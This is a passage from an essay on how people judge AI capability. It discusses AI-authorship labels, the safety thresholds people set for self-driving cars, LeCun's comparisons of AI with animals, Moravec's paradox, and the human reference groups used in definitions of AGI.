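The researchers tested whether the penalty arises only because AI stories are worse and the label alerts readers to faults they would otherwise miss. They took five stories by people, winners of a magazine's competition between 2018 and 2022, and told some readers that an AI model had written them. The penalty still appeared, and it was almost exactly the same when readers heard that a person had written the story with an AI model's help.

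Readers who believed that AI was involved found the writing less authentic, and the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. In two experiments, they also asked whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, but this did not explain the penalty. Two lines of research that measured feelings of threat have therefore found little support for them as an explanation, although they seemed a natural one for Santoro and Monin's result.

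Caring about authenticity isn't obviously unfair. A reader may reasonably want a poem about grief to come from someone who has grieved, and enjoy it less on learning that it didn't. But in several of the experiments readers also rated the text lower in quality, and it is harder to see why the quality of the same words should depend on who wrote them. According to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, a review by Alwin de Rooij of nearly 200 measured effects found that knowing an image is AI-made even changes how people perceive its colour and brightness, which is not a matter of having a considered view of what art is for.

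Outside the laboratory, most pictures have no label, so people guess whether a human or an AI made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a test that Scott Alexander posted on his blog in 2024. It showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which ones a human had made and which was their favourite. The median reader got 60% right. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-made.

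Of the 11,123 people who took part, 9,152 judged the origin of their own favourite picture. They called it human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. For all 50 pictures, whether made by a human or by AI, people were more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. But in every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people picked an AI-made favourite and believed that a human had made it.

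A critic who believes that no machine could make a picture worth loving can take this test, love a machine's picture and assume a person made it. He can then keep both his belief and his standard, because he doesn't find out that a machine's picture met the standard.

Chen and colleagues are careful about the cause, since people may take their own pleasure as a sign of a human maker, or they may like a picture more because they have already decided that a human made it. People who took the blog's test named their favourite only after judging all 50 pictures, so they could have chosen among those they had called human. The researchers therefore also went back to an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, a guess of "human" was 11.5 percentage points more likely, even though the AI poems had the higher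 ratings. This still doesn't prove that liking came first, because something else about a poem, such as a sense that the writer meant it, could produce both judgments. The people in the larger sample were also volunteers from one blog's readership, who may not resemble the public much.

### How safe a car has to be

It is hard to say what the right standard for art would be, but for driving we can at least count crashes. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. They surveyed 4,566 people in three studies and registered their predictions beforehand.

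In the first study, 1,745 people imagined ordering a ride, half in a self-driving car and half with a human driver whose safety record the company knew. They used a slider to show how much safer than the average driver the car or person would have to be. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than average. At the higher levels of safety, people were also less willing to ride in the car than with an equally safe human. Researchers had estimated in a report for RAND that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

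People expect more of self-driving cars partly because they think they drive well themselves. Shariff and colleagues asked what share of accidents would disappear if everybody drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66%. The better people thought they drove, the safer they required the car to be. This is sensible given their belief, because someone who really has a third as many accidents as the average driver would be safer driving themselves than riding in a car that is only 10% safer than average.

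Most of them can't be as good as they think, though the 66% figure doesn't prove this by itself. If a few reckless drivers cause most of the crashes, most of the others really are safer than average. So in the second study the researchers asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, but only half of all drivers can be in the safer half, however crashes are spread.

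If people were demanding only because they overrate their own driving, correcting that belief should make them less demanding. In their third study, with 1,925 participants, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. Self-ratings dropped from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and people demanded less of human drivers but not measurably less of self-driving cars. Across the whole study, a self-driving car had to be safer than 79% of drivers on average before people would ride in it, while a human driver had to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person.

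Some of this aversion may be ordinary caution. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish how a self-driving car compares with people, and the smaller the improvement, the more miles it takes. A passenger who hears "10% safer" has to trust a number that nobody could have confirmed before the cars were common. The researchers told respondents to assume the number was true, but doubts about a company's figures are hard to set aside. The answers were also hypothetical, as the researchers acknowledge, and there are plenty of anecdotes about nervous passengers who relaxed once they were in the car. A few respondents leaned toward the self-driving car instead. In the second study, 19 people said they would ride in one that was among the very worst drivers in the country, and only one said the same of a human driver.

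These people applied a double standard, since they asked more of a machine than of a person doing the same job. But they did not move the goalposts. Unlike Sam, they named their threshold in advance, before any car had reached it.

None of these experiments followed the same people through a series of AI results. The researchers questioned each person in one sitting, usually to compare one group with another, so they could show that mentioning AI shifts people's ratings but not that any individual moved the goalposts. A slow but not especially difficult study could test for that by asking a few hundred people what a program must do to count as a good driver or a good novelist, keeping their answers, and asking the same people again once a program had done it.

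### Who gains from a higher or lower standard

The participants in the experiments were ordinary people with little at stake, but many people on both sides of the public debate about what machines can do have a lot to gain or lose.

People may change the standard because AI threatens their income. *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026), a collection of research abstracts, includes a working paper by Sueyoul Kim, Ginger Zhe Jin and Eungik Lee about Pixiv, a website for anime and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent AI image generator, illustrators who didn't take up AI posted significantly less, and illustrations on the site attracted fewer bookmarks. An illustrator in that position has an obvious reason to insist that AI pictures aren't really art, and also to want them labelled. If people rate work lower when AI helped make it, a law requiring disclosure would both inform the public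 accurately and protect the price of human work.

Companies gain by announcing that a standard has been met, and sometimes they promise to meet one that nobody asked for. Advocates of self-driving cars have repeatedly claimed that the cars will eventually cut traffic deaths by 90% or more, and some have put the figure at 94%. According to Shariff and colleagues, the claim came from counting the deaths in which human error was the immediate cause, then assuming that self-driving cars would prevent all of them and cause no new kinds of accident. They think this was an overpromise, and possibly bad for business too, because people are especially angry when a safety device hurts someone. In one experiment they describe, participants awarded larger damages for a fire that started in a smoke alarm than for one that started in a refrigerator. A company that has promised to prevent 90% of traffic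 deaths can't fairly accuse the public of moving the goalposts for expecting it to do so.

Critics who have argued for twenty years that machines can't do something find it embarrassing to concede that they now can, and raising a new objection is easier than apologizing. Dreyfus's own account of repeatedly revising his case suggests that he felt this pressure. AI's supporters can feel it too, as Papert did when he softened Simon's forecast. Some people resist it. Raj and colleagues published the claim that AI labels make no difference, and then published a great deal of evidence that they do.

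None of these motives makes an argument wrong. Suppose that when the image generator appeared, a comic artist on Pixiv had said it couldn't keep a style consistent from one panel to the next. She would have had every reason to hope this was true, but she would also have had a point. The working paper found that comic artists lost less than illustrators and attributed this to comics' need for closely matched images.

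When someone has a motive for making a claim, that is a good reason not to simply take their word for it. If a company reports the results of its own test, or an illustrator says that AI pictures don't move her, it is worth finding out whether people with less at stake agree. But once someone gives a reason that anybody can check, it no longer matters much why they gave it, and people who disagree still have to answer it.

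## Comparing AI with animals, and the distance from animals to the best humans

When Sam said that a rat in a maze did better than the company's program, he named both an animal and a task, so Ruth could check his claim. Public comparisons between AI and animals often name only the animal. Many of them come from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind much of computer vision, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025.

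In June 2023 LeCun told a conference in Paris that researchers were missing something big they needed to reach even "dog intelligence". TheWrap reported him saying that AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to load a dishwasher. According to Citi Newsroom, he said a ten-year-old could learn that "in 10 minutes". In 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that we first needed at least a hint of how to design one smarter than a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, his reasons were that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. By the summer of 2026 he was comparing AI with rats. The Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he told the BBC even the most advanced systems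 understand the physical world less well than a rat does.

LeCun probably didn't change his standard, since that July he was also still talking about cats. If he did change it, he lowered it, because most people would rank a rat below a dog. He can use the animals interchangeably because his reasons apply to all of them.

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes the April 2026 lecture in which he set out the main reason most fully. He said that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and that almost none of those that take actions can predict what their actions will do. He wants to give them a world model, which predicts how an action the system is considering would change the present state of the world. With one, a system can plan by trying out actions in the model before choosing. A cat on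 a window ledge presumably does something like this when it looks at a shelf and decides not to jump.

Saying that AI is "not as smart as a cat" combines two claims. One is that cats do better at tasks that depend on foreseeing the physical results of one's own actions, which could be tested. The other, which no test will settle, is that these tasks matter more to intelligence than tasks cats can't do, such as passing the bar exam.

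French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun conceded in 2026 that language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, though he thinks they offer no path to human-level intelligence. The journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that a few weeks later he called them "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, and said this was why we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence. He has a large stake in this argument because his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so evidence from people who don't work for him would be useful.

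### Moravec's paradox

LeCun's contrast between the bar exam and the dishwasher is an example of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers do things that adults find hard, such as playing draughts, and very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract reasoning is very recent, and people do it slowly and with effort. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels, so we underestimate how hard the old skills are, because the brain does most of that work without our noticing. Scott Alexander points out in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that the brain solves complicated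 equations in milliseconds when we catch a ball, yet most of us can't multiply two two-digit numbers in our heads.

An AI system can beat experts at mathematics and still move worse than a cat because evolution has refined movement for far longer than the abilities people use to do mathematics. The best mathematician alive is much better at proofs than other people, but nobody's brain evolved to do proofs.

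A second possible reason is that mathematicians write their work down. LeCun stresses that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a model trained on text learns plenty of algebra but very little about how to walk. If the trouble is mainly a lack of data, enough video and robot experience might fix it fairly quickly, but if engineers have to reproduce something that took evolution so long, they may need more than data. The paradox is only a rough pattern, because seeing is among our oldest skills and programs were labelling photographs about as well as trained people by 2015.

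### Language models in an animal laboratory

The most direct test of LeCun's claim would be to give an AI system experiments designed for animals. Animal-AI, first released in 2019, is a simulated arena for doing this, with walls, ramps, tunnels and coloured balls. A player gains points by reaching food (green and yellow balls) and loses them for touching red balls or taking too long. Researchers built 900 tasks for it, based on laboratory studies of animals, and sorted them into ten levels. In level 1, the player only has to get the food. Level 8 tests whether the player understands that a ball still exists when it rolls out of sight, and level 10 requires the use of tools.

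Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models that could read images. They used 40 of the tasks, four from each level, because 59 children aged six to ten had already done those 40 in an earlier study. After each move, the model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script that turned its character by a set number of degrees or moved it forward a set number of steps.

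The children did convincingly better on every level. The models completed some of the tasks in the first two levels and only occasionally succeeded on later ones. They also never beat the ten best programs from a 2019 competition, though those programs had trained in the arena. The researchers then gave the models a worked example, to match the two-minute video that the children had watched, and retested them on the first three levels. The example made little difference overall, although GPT-4o's score on level 3 rose to the bottom of the children's usual range.

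The conditions favoured the children, as Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge. A child could steer from moment to moment, while a model had to commit to a whole script and got no visual feedback until it ended. A model that turned right round could miss a ball that lay halfway through the turn. Models often lined up almost correctly, went past the ball and had to come back. They were limited to 30 scripts per task. The children could also learn from one task to the next, whereas the models started afresh each time. The researchers also acknowledge that steering may have been so difficult that it hid what the models understood. If so, the scores would measure the models' performance but be a poor guide to their competence.

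Mecattaf and colleagues also cite an earlier study whose result is harder to attribute to the controls. Models looked at pictures of stacked blocks and had to say whether each tower was stable. Only one of the models, GPT-4V, did better than guessing.

The tasks come from animal research, but these experiments tested no animals and compared the models with children. The tasks also required writing scripts, which a cat can't do. The results therefore support LeCun's general point about physical understanding, as it applied to the models of 2024, but they don't show that those models understood the physical world less well than a cat does. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the newest ones might not do as badly.

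### From the mouse to Einstein

People who rank AI against animals often also ask how long it will take to get from animal level to human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that most forecasters misjudge the distances. As Alexander reports the argument, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense compared with the tiny gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, whether measured by number of neurons, brain structure or amount of evolution. We tend to imagine that the two gaps are about equal. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore match an ordinary person on one day and Einstein the next.

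If this were right, programs should cross the human range, from a beginner to the best human, very quickly. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long the crossing took in several games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it at about 49 years, from 1957, when a program was reportedly playing at a beginner's rating of 800, to 2006, when a program's rating of 2902 passed the best human rating. (Deep Blue's victory in 1997 isn't used as the end date, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.) The starting date comes from a graph with no stated source, but an error of several years would hardly matter. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that the crossing in Go took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 until 2017.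 English draughts also took over 30 years, and in the video game StarCraft programs took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

Labelling photographs is the exception, because programs crossed the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the crossing at three years, from 2012 to 2015. It uses five untrained volunteers as the beginners and one practised annotator as the top of the range. Before 2012, programs had done worse than the untrained volunteers for at least 14 years. In chess, the first complete program seems to have played about as well as a beginner straight away, but programs then took much longer to cross the human range.

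Grace's figures are strong evidence against a general rule that AI crosses the human range very quickly. They don't fully refute Yudkowsky, because his argument is about intelligence in general and each of these programs did only one thing. Go can also support either side, since programs played at amateur level for decades before AlphaGo quickly surpassed the professionals.

### Alexander's explanations, nine years on

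Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and in 2017 he considered several ways to reconcile them. There is now more evidence with which to test those explanations.

He took the first from Grace. People vary in ability partly because harmful mutations keep appearing in every generation. Breaking a random piece of a machine makes it work worse, but this doesn't tell us how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. Two brains can therefore be nearly identical and still perform very differently. This undermines Yudkowsky's inference that, because human brains are similar, engineers have only a short distance to cover between them. But it doesn't predict how long AI should take to cross any range of ability, so no recent AI result could count for or against it. Alexander thought it didn't address the main puzzle, since a mouse still seems much further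 from an ordinary person than that person is from Einstein.

His second explanation is close to Moravec's. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of *Minecraft* blocks. Our brains may be so specialised for things like swinging through trees that playing chess is a similar workaround. The worst players would then be about as bad as it is possible to be, while the best would have somehow found a way to use more of their brains' power. The human range should therefore be wide in chess and narrow in skills that evolved long ago, such as seeing, which fits the crossing times for chess and ImageNet. The explanation also fits models that could pass a bar exam but were worse than children at fetching a ball.

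Alexander thought driving was a problem for this explanation. Driving relies on old skills such as recognising things and steering around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. LeCun's remark about cars in 2026 doesn't tell us where they fall in the human range, because it came without crash figures and he was asking for a car that can drive itself everywhere. A car that drives very well in a dozen cities would fail that standard.

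The third explanation is that a program is rarely at a human level across a whole task. It is far better than people at some parts and far worse at others, and the average happens to fall within the human range. This explanation has held up best. LeCun and his opponents disagree about almost everything else, but he grants that language models are superhuman at some things while insisting that they are hopeless at others. Alexander was puzzled that the average fell within the human range so often. A reader, alexsloat, suggested in the comments that we only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so nobody pits a person against a computer at compiling spreadsheets.

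Alexander leaned towards a fourth explanation, that Yudkowsky was wrong about the distances and the human range is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved steadily on this scale would spend most of its time within the human range. The biological evidence is ambiguous. On one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is therefore larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee as a difference (5 against 2), but smaller as a ratio (3 against 5).

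He noticed with alarm that if evolution got from apes to us so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once you have the basic design, just as it is easy to make a bigger hydrogen bomb by adding more hydrogen. In 2017 he said this didn't match how AI was progressing. By 2026 many people in the industry believed something very similar about language models, and LeCun was calling these people "LLM pilled" for it. Whether they are right is still in dispute.

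Recent systems raise a more basic problem for the fourth explanation and for Yudkowsky's argument. Both place a mouse, an ordinary person and Einstein on one line, and disagree only about the spacing. A machine moving along that line would have to pass the mouse before it reached any human. At a 2026 conference, LeCun put current systems below a rat in understanding the physical world and above humans in translation. He may be wrong about the rat, and he didn't say which translators he meant. But if he is even roughly right, the systems have no single position on the line, and it makes little sense to ask how far they are from Einstein.

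### No single ladder

Alexander partly recognized this in 2017, when he remarked that mice can't play chess. Mice have no level of chess skill at all, so nobody can say how long a chess program should take to progress from mice to humans.

For other tasks the order is different, and people may rank near the bottom. Plenty of animals outrun us, and a dog can follow a scent that we can't detect. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, mention pigeons that found their way home from more than 100 kilometres away, and crows and their relatives, which seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do. They also observe that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for getting home, or a person intelligent for learning to walk, because nearly every member of the species can do it. This observation counts against treating a cat's jump as intelligence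 only when a machine can't match it.

LeCun has argued against a single scale. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper he co-wrote, which says that evolution has made human intelligence highly specialised and that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had already rejected this kind of argument, saying that brains are extremely general and that his opponents confuse being general with being able to solve every possible problem. He has a point, since a person can learn chess, law and plumbing, and a pigeon can't. But even a very general learner can be better at some things than others, so generality doesn't put every skill on one scale. If LeCun's paper is right, "smarter than a cat" can't mean higher on a common scale,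 and LeCun would do better to say which of the cat's abilities he means.

The same goes for anyone who makes such a comparison. Sam's remark about the rat made sense because rats and the program both find their way around. When he moved on to tourists he was still talking about navigation, so his comparisons form a sensible order for that task. If he had said instead that the program couldn't smell cheese, he would have changed the task, and Ruth could fairly have asked what that had to do with getting to the cathedral.

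### An idealised picture of people

Psychologists who compare humans with animals have argued about fair tests for over a century, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks people who judge AI should learn from them. He says that for most of that time they worried mainly about anthropomorphism, which means crediting animals with human-like minds on too little evidence. LeCun has the same worry about chatbots, which he says fool us into thinking they are smart because they handle language. But psychologists now also recognise the opposite mistake. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner calls one form of it anthropofabulation, which means judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

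In some experiments comparing chimpanzees with children, researchers tested the children on the lap of someone they knew, and the chimpanzees through Plexiglas with a stranger on the other side. People overlooked the difference because they assumed that a human's success couldn't depend on such conditions.

Buckner finds the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far too much data. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Critics add that a child can learn what something is from a single example. Buckner replies that they undercount the child's examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides at least 6,000 views of it from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and recordings from rats show that the brain can also rehearse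 routes the animal has never taken. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

This reply is convincing about the toy but less so about AlphaGo. Each of Lee's games would have to count as about 2,000 to make up the difference, and Buckner doesn't claim that it should. He shows that the usual count is unfair to machines, but he doesn't establish what a fair count would be.

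His argument does weaken LeCun's dishwasher example. A ten-year-old who learns to load a dishwasher in ten minutes has already spent ten years looking at plates and picking things up. LeCun can hardly object to counting those years. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. That may be a good reason to train machines on video, but it also means that the child loading the dishwasher is drawing on an enormous amount of data, so the ten minutes can't show that children learn from very little.

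Buckner makes a similar reply to critics who took images that fool neural networks as proof that networks see nothing as we do. Researchers can produce pictures that look meaningless to us but that a network confidently labels as some familiar object. The networks had to choose each label from a fixed list, and nobody had tested people under the same constraint. When experimenters did, people could predict with high accuracy which label the network had chosen. The networks' answers are therefore less alien than they first seemed, though hackers can still exploit this weakness.

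Buckner proposes examining the human side of a comparison as sceptically as the machine side. The Animal-AI study partly did this by using scores from actual children, which were far from perfect. On the tool-use level, where the models scored close to zero, a fair number of the children did no better than at least one of the models.

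## Choosing between average people, professionals and the best

Sam compared the program first with tourists and then with the city's best taxi driver, but he never explained why the driver was the more important comparison. The right comparison depends on what someone wants the program for. A tourist deciding whether to follow it only needs it to be better than his own sense of direction. A taxi company that hopes to replace its drivers should compare it with the drivers it employs. Someone who hopes the program will find routes that nobody knows should compare it with the best driver.

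The right comparison class usually depends on what would happen without the system. If a machine is going to replace somebody, it should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. CheXNet, a program from 2017, looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, and in its developers' test it did better than three of the four radiologists they compared it with. It is also better than 99% of humanity, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, but untrained people don't read a hospital's X-rays, so the hospital needs to know how the program compares with its own radiologists. A clinic with no radiologist might reasonably want a program that did worse than all four, if the alternative is a two-week wait.

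If an AI system is meant to help people, the comparison is with what its typical user could do alone. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on how to rank AI systems, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) write that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, makes better pictures than most people can draw. That is good enough for someone who can't draw and wants a birthday card, but not for a magazine that would otherwise pay an illustrator. The typical user also has to be able to operate the system. Morris and colleagues thought DALL-E 2 might do worse in practice than in principle, because most people found it hard to write instructions that produced its best pictures.

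For new discoveries, the relevant comparison is with the best experts. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this task. A program that predicted shapes about as well as an average biochemist would tell top scientists little they couldn't work out themselves, though a cheap one could still be useful for proteins that nobody had worked on yet.

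A legal minimum for safety needs a different comparison, because it protects people who never chose to use the machine. A passenger can decide that a self-driving car is better than his own driving after a long day at work, but the cyclist in the next lane has no say. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", not just as safe as whoever would otherwise have been driving.

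One result can therefore be good enough for one purpose and too poor for another. Changing the comparison group because the decision has changed isn't moving the goalposts, but changing it while the decision stays the same is more suspicious. The choice of group stops mattering once a system outperforms every human, as chess computers have for about twenty years.

### Legg's bar and Marcus's calculator

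In 2023 Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote on Twitter that he used "AGI" to mean a system that does better than typical humans on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". He thought it wasn't too far off. He added that some people now wanted to define AGI so strictly that most humans wouldn't qualify, which he took as a sign of how much progress there had been.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in his newsletter, comparing this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He wrote that humans are terrible at multiplying long numbers, but he would never buy a calculator that was merely better at it than the average human, or even the best one, because he expects a calculator to be right every time.

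Legg was asking whether a machine has the general ability that people have. A test that most people fail must require more than that ability. Marcus was asking whether he could rely on a machine to do what he told it to. Both can be right, because a system could be as generally able as a typical person and still be too unreliable to be worth buying. A pocket calculator is well worth buying, though no one thinks it has general intelligence.

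The calculator example proves less than Marcus suggests, though. He can insist on perfect arithmetic because very accurate calculators are already cheap, and any new one has to compete with those rather than with people. Perfect diagnoses aren't available from anyone, so a machine that made fewer mistakes than doctors would be well worth having. Marcus has a stronger case when he objects to a chatbot making things up in a biography, because a decent human biographer, who would otherwise do the job, doesn't do that.

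Marcus also accused Legg of moving the goalposts by lowering the standard so that big technology companies could declare victory too early. About eighteen months earlier, Marcus had described AGI as flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He had also offered Elon Musk a bet about when AGI would arrive. Morris and colleagues list the five tasks he proposed: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Marcus says ordinary people could do three of these but not the other two, presumably the program and the proofs.

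Marcus deserves credit for putting demanding criteria on record before the argument began, but his charge against Legg is harder to defend. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg had popularised AGI as the name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is close to what he wrote in 2023. Legg is a co-author, though, and the paper came out at about the time of the quarrel, so this is hardly independent evidence. An older description sets no human standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, quotes the 2007 book that took its title from Legg's term. The book's editors described systems that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones.

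Marcus also restated Legg's standard in a weaker form that is much easier to mock. Legg wrote of "virtually all" cognitive tasks, while Marcus wrote of doing better than untrained people on "many tasks", or beating them "most of the time".

### Whom the definitions compare with

Two years later, Marcus was one of more than thirty people who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Plenty of well-educated adults couldn't write a short program, let alone a perfect one of 10,000 lines, so in that respect this standard is easier than the one he offered Musk. Co-writing the paper doesn't necessarily mean he has given up his own criteria, but it suggests he no longer thinks a standard based on one human being is too low to be worth stating.

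The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated when AGI would arrive. The institute wrote a detailed definition of AGI so that they would know what to forecast.

| Source | Reference group | What a system has to do |
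|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill in question | Reach the median of that group on most cognitive tasks to count as "Competent AGI". Higher levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level is above every human |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Score 100% across ten abilities, each with equal weight |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults who completed secondary school | No pass mark. The system gets a percentile on each of ten mental faculties, with the median and the 99th percentile as landmarks |
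| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Beat that professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

A definition that refers to a different person for each task sets a much higher standard than one that refers to a single person. Nobody is in the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and translators at once, so the institute's standard is far beyond any human being. It is reasonable if the question is when machines could take over most office work, because an employer can hire a different person for each job. The limit on cost also suits that question, because a machine that did the work very well at a hundred times the wage would replace few people.

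Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid this. They write that their definition is of human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that it excludes any "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge of all educated people. They also say their measure doesn't directly predict automation.

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, set a standard somewhere in between. They compare a system on each task with adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English they would count only people who are literate and fluent. This is sensible for any single task. But few people are as good as the median skilled adult at most skills, so even "Competent AGI" may be beyond most people, depending on which tasks one includes.

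"Levels of AGI" doesn't consistently apply its rule of comparing AI with skilled adults. It rates DALL-E 2 as "Expert", meaning at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because it makes better pictures than most people are able to draw. But most people aren't skilled at drawing, so being better than they are doesn't show whether DALL-E 2 is at the level of a middling art student or a professional illustrator.

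Requiring several abilities at once also sets a higher standard, even when the comparison is with ordinary people. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. If these faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the share must be larger, but it is surely a minority.

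For the same reason, one should be careful with their remark that such a system matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but everyone in the sample could still be better than the system on at least one of the ten. The claim is much safer for their other landmark, the 99th percentile. At most 1% of people beat a system at that level on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten, and it matches the other 90% or more on all of them.

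An overall score can hide the opposite problem, the complete lack of an important ability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile could do calculus but couldn't tell you what happened this morning, so the 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was just over half as capable as a well-educated adult. Newer models may have a different profile.

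People can also dispute how precisely "well-educated adult" defines a group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for specifying its reference class. This seems a bit generous, since the phrase could cover both a school-leaver with good grades and a professor. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, and they cite Hendrycks and colleagues among those efforts. Their proposal specifies a minimum level of schooling and would have a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions.

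*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the well-educated-adult definition doesn't say whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. This affects what the definition is useful for, because someone using a system as an assistant will be there to prompt it, whereas an employer who has replaced a member of staff with one would prefer not to have to prompt it.

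Even a carefully defined standard can be described inconsistently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, put the date at 2050. According to the main text, the question was about the 90th-percentile professional. But a footnote defines the date as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel probably saw the detailed wording in the main text, so quoting the 2050 forecast with the footnote's definition would attribute to the experts a view about a much harder standard.

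Yann LeCun and his co-authors want to drop the goal of matching humans. The Decoder reports that they instead propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do and can also do tasks we can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills. This may be a better goal, but "exceed humans" doesn't specify which humans. A system that quickly learned to beat a club chess player would exceed humans at chess if the comparison is with club players, but might not if it is with the best players.

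### The careful and competent driver

Officials have had to choose which human drivers to compare self-driving vehicles with, and defend that choice in public. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for their joint report of January 2022. A self-driving vehicle could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied to their consultation agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that.

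The 2024 Act used the careful and competent driver as its minimum standard, and added that British roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the draft safety principles, explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who can drive well but don't always bother, as well as people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

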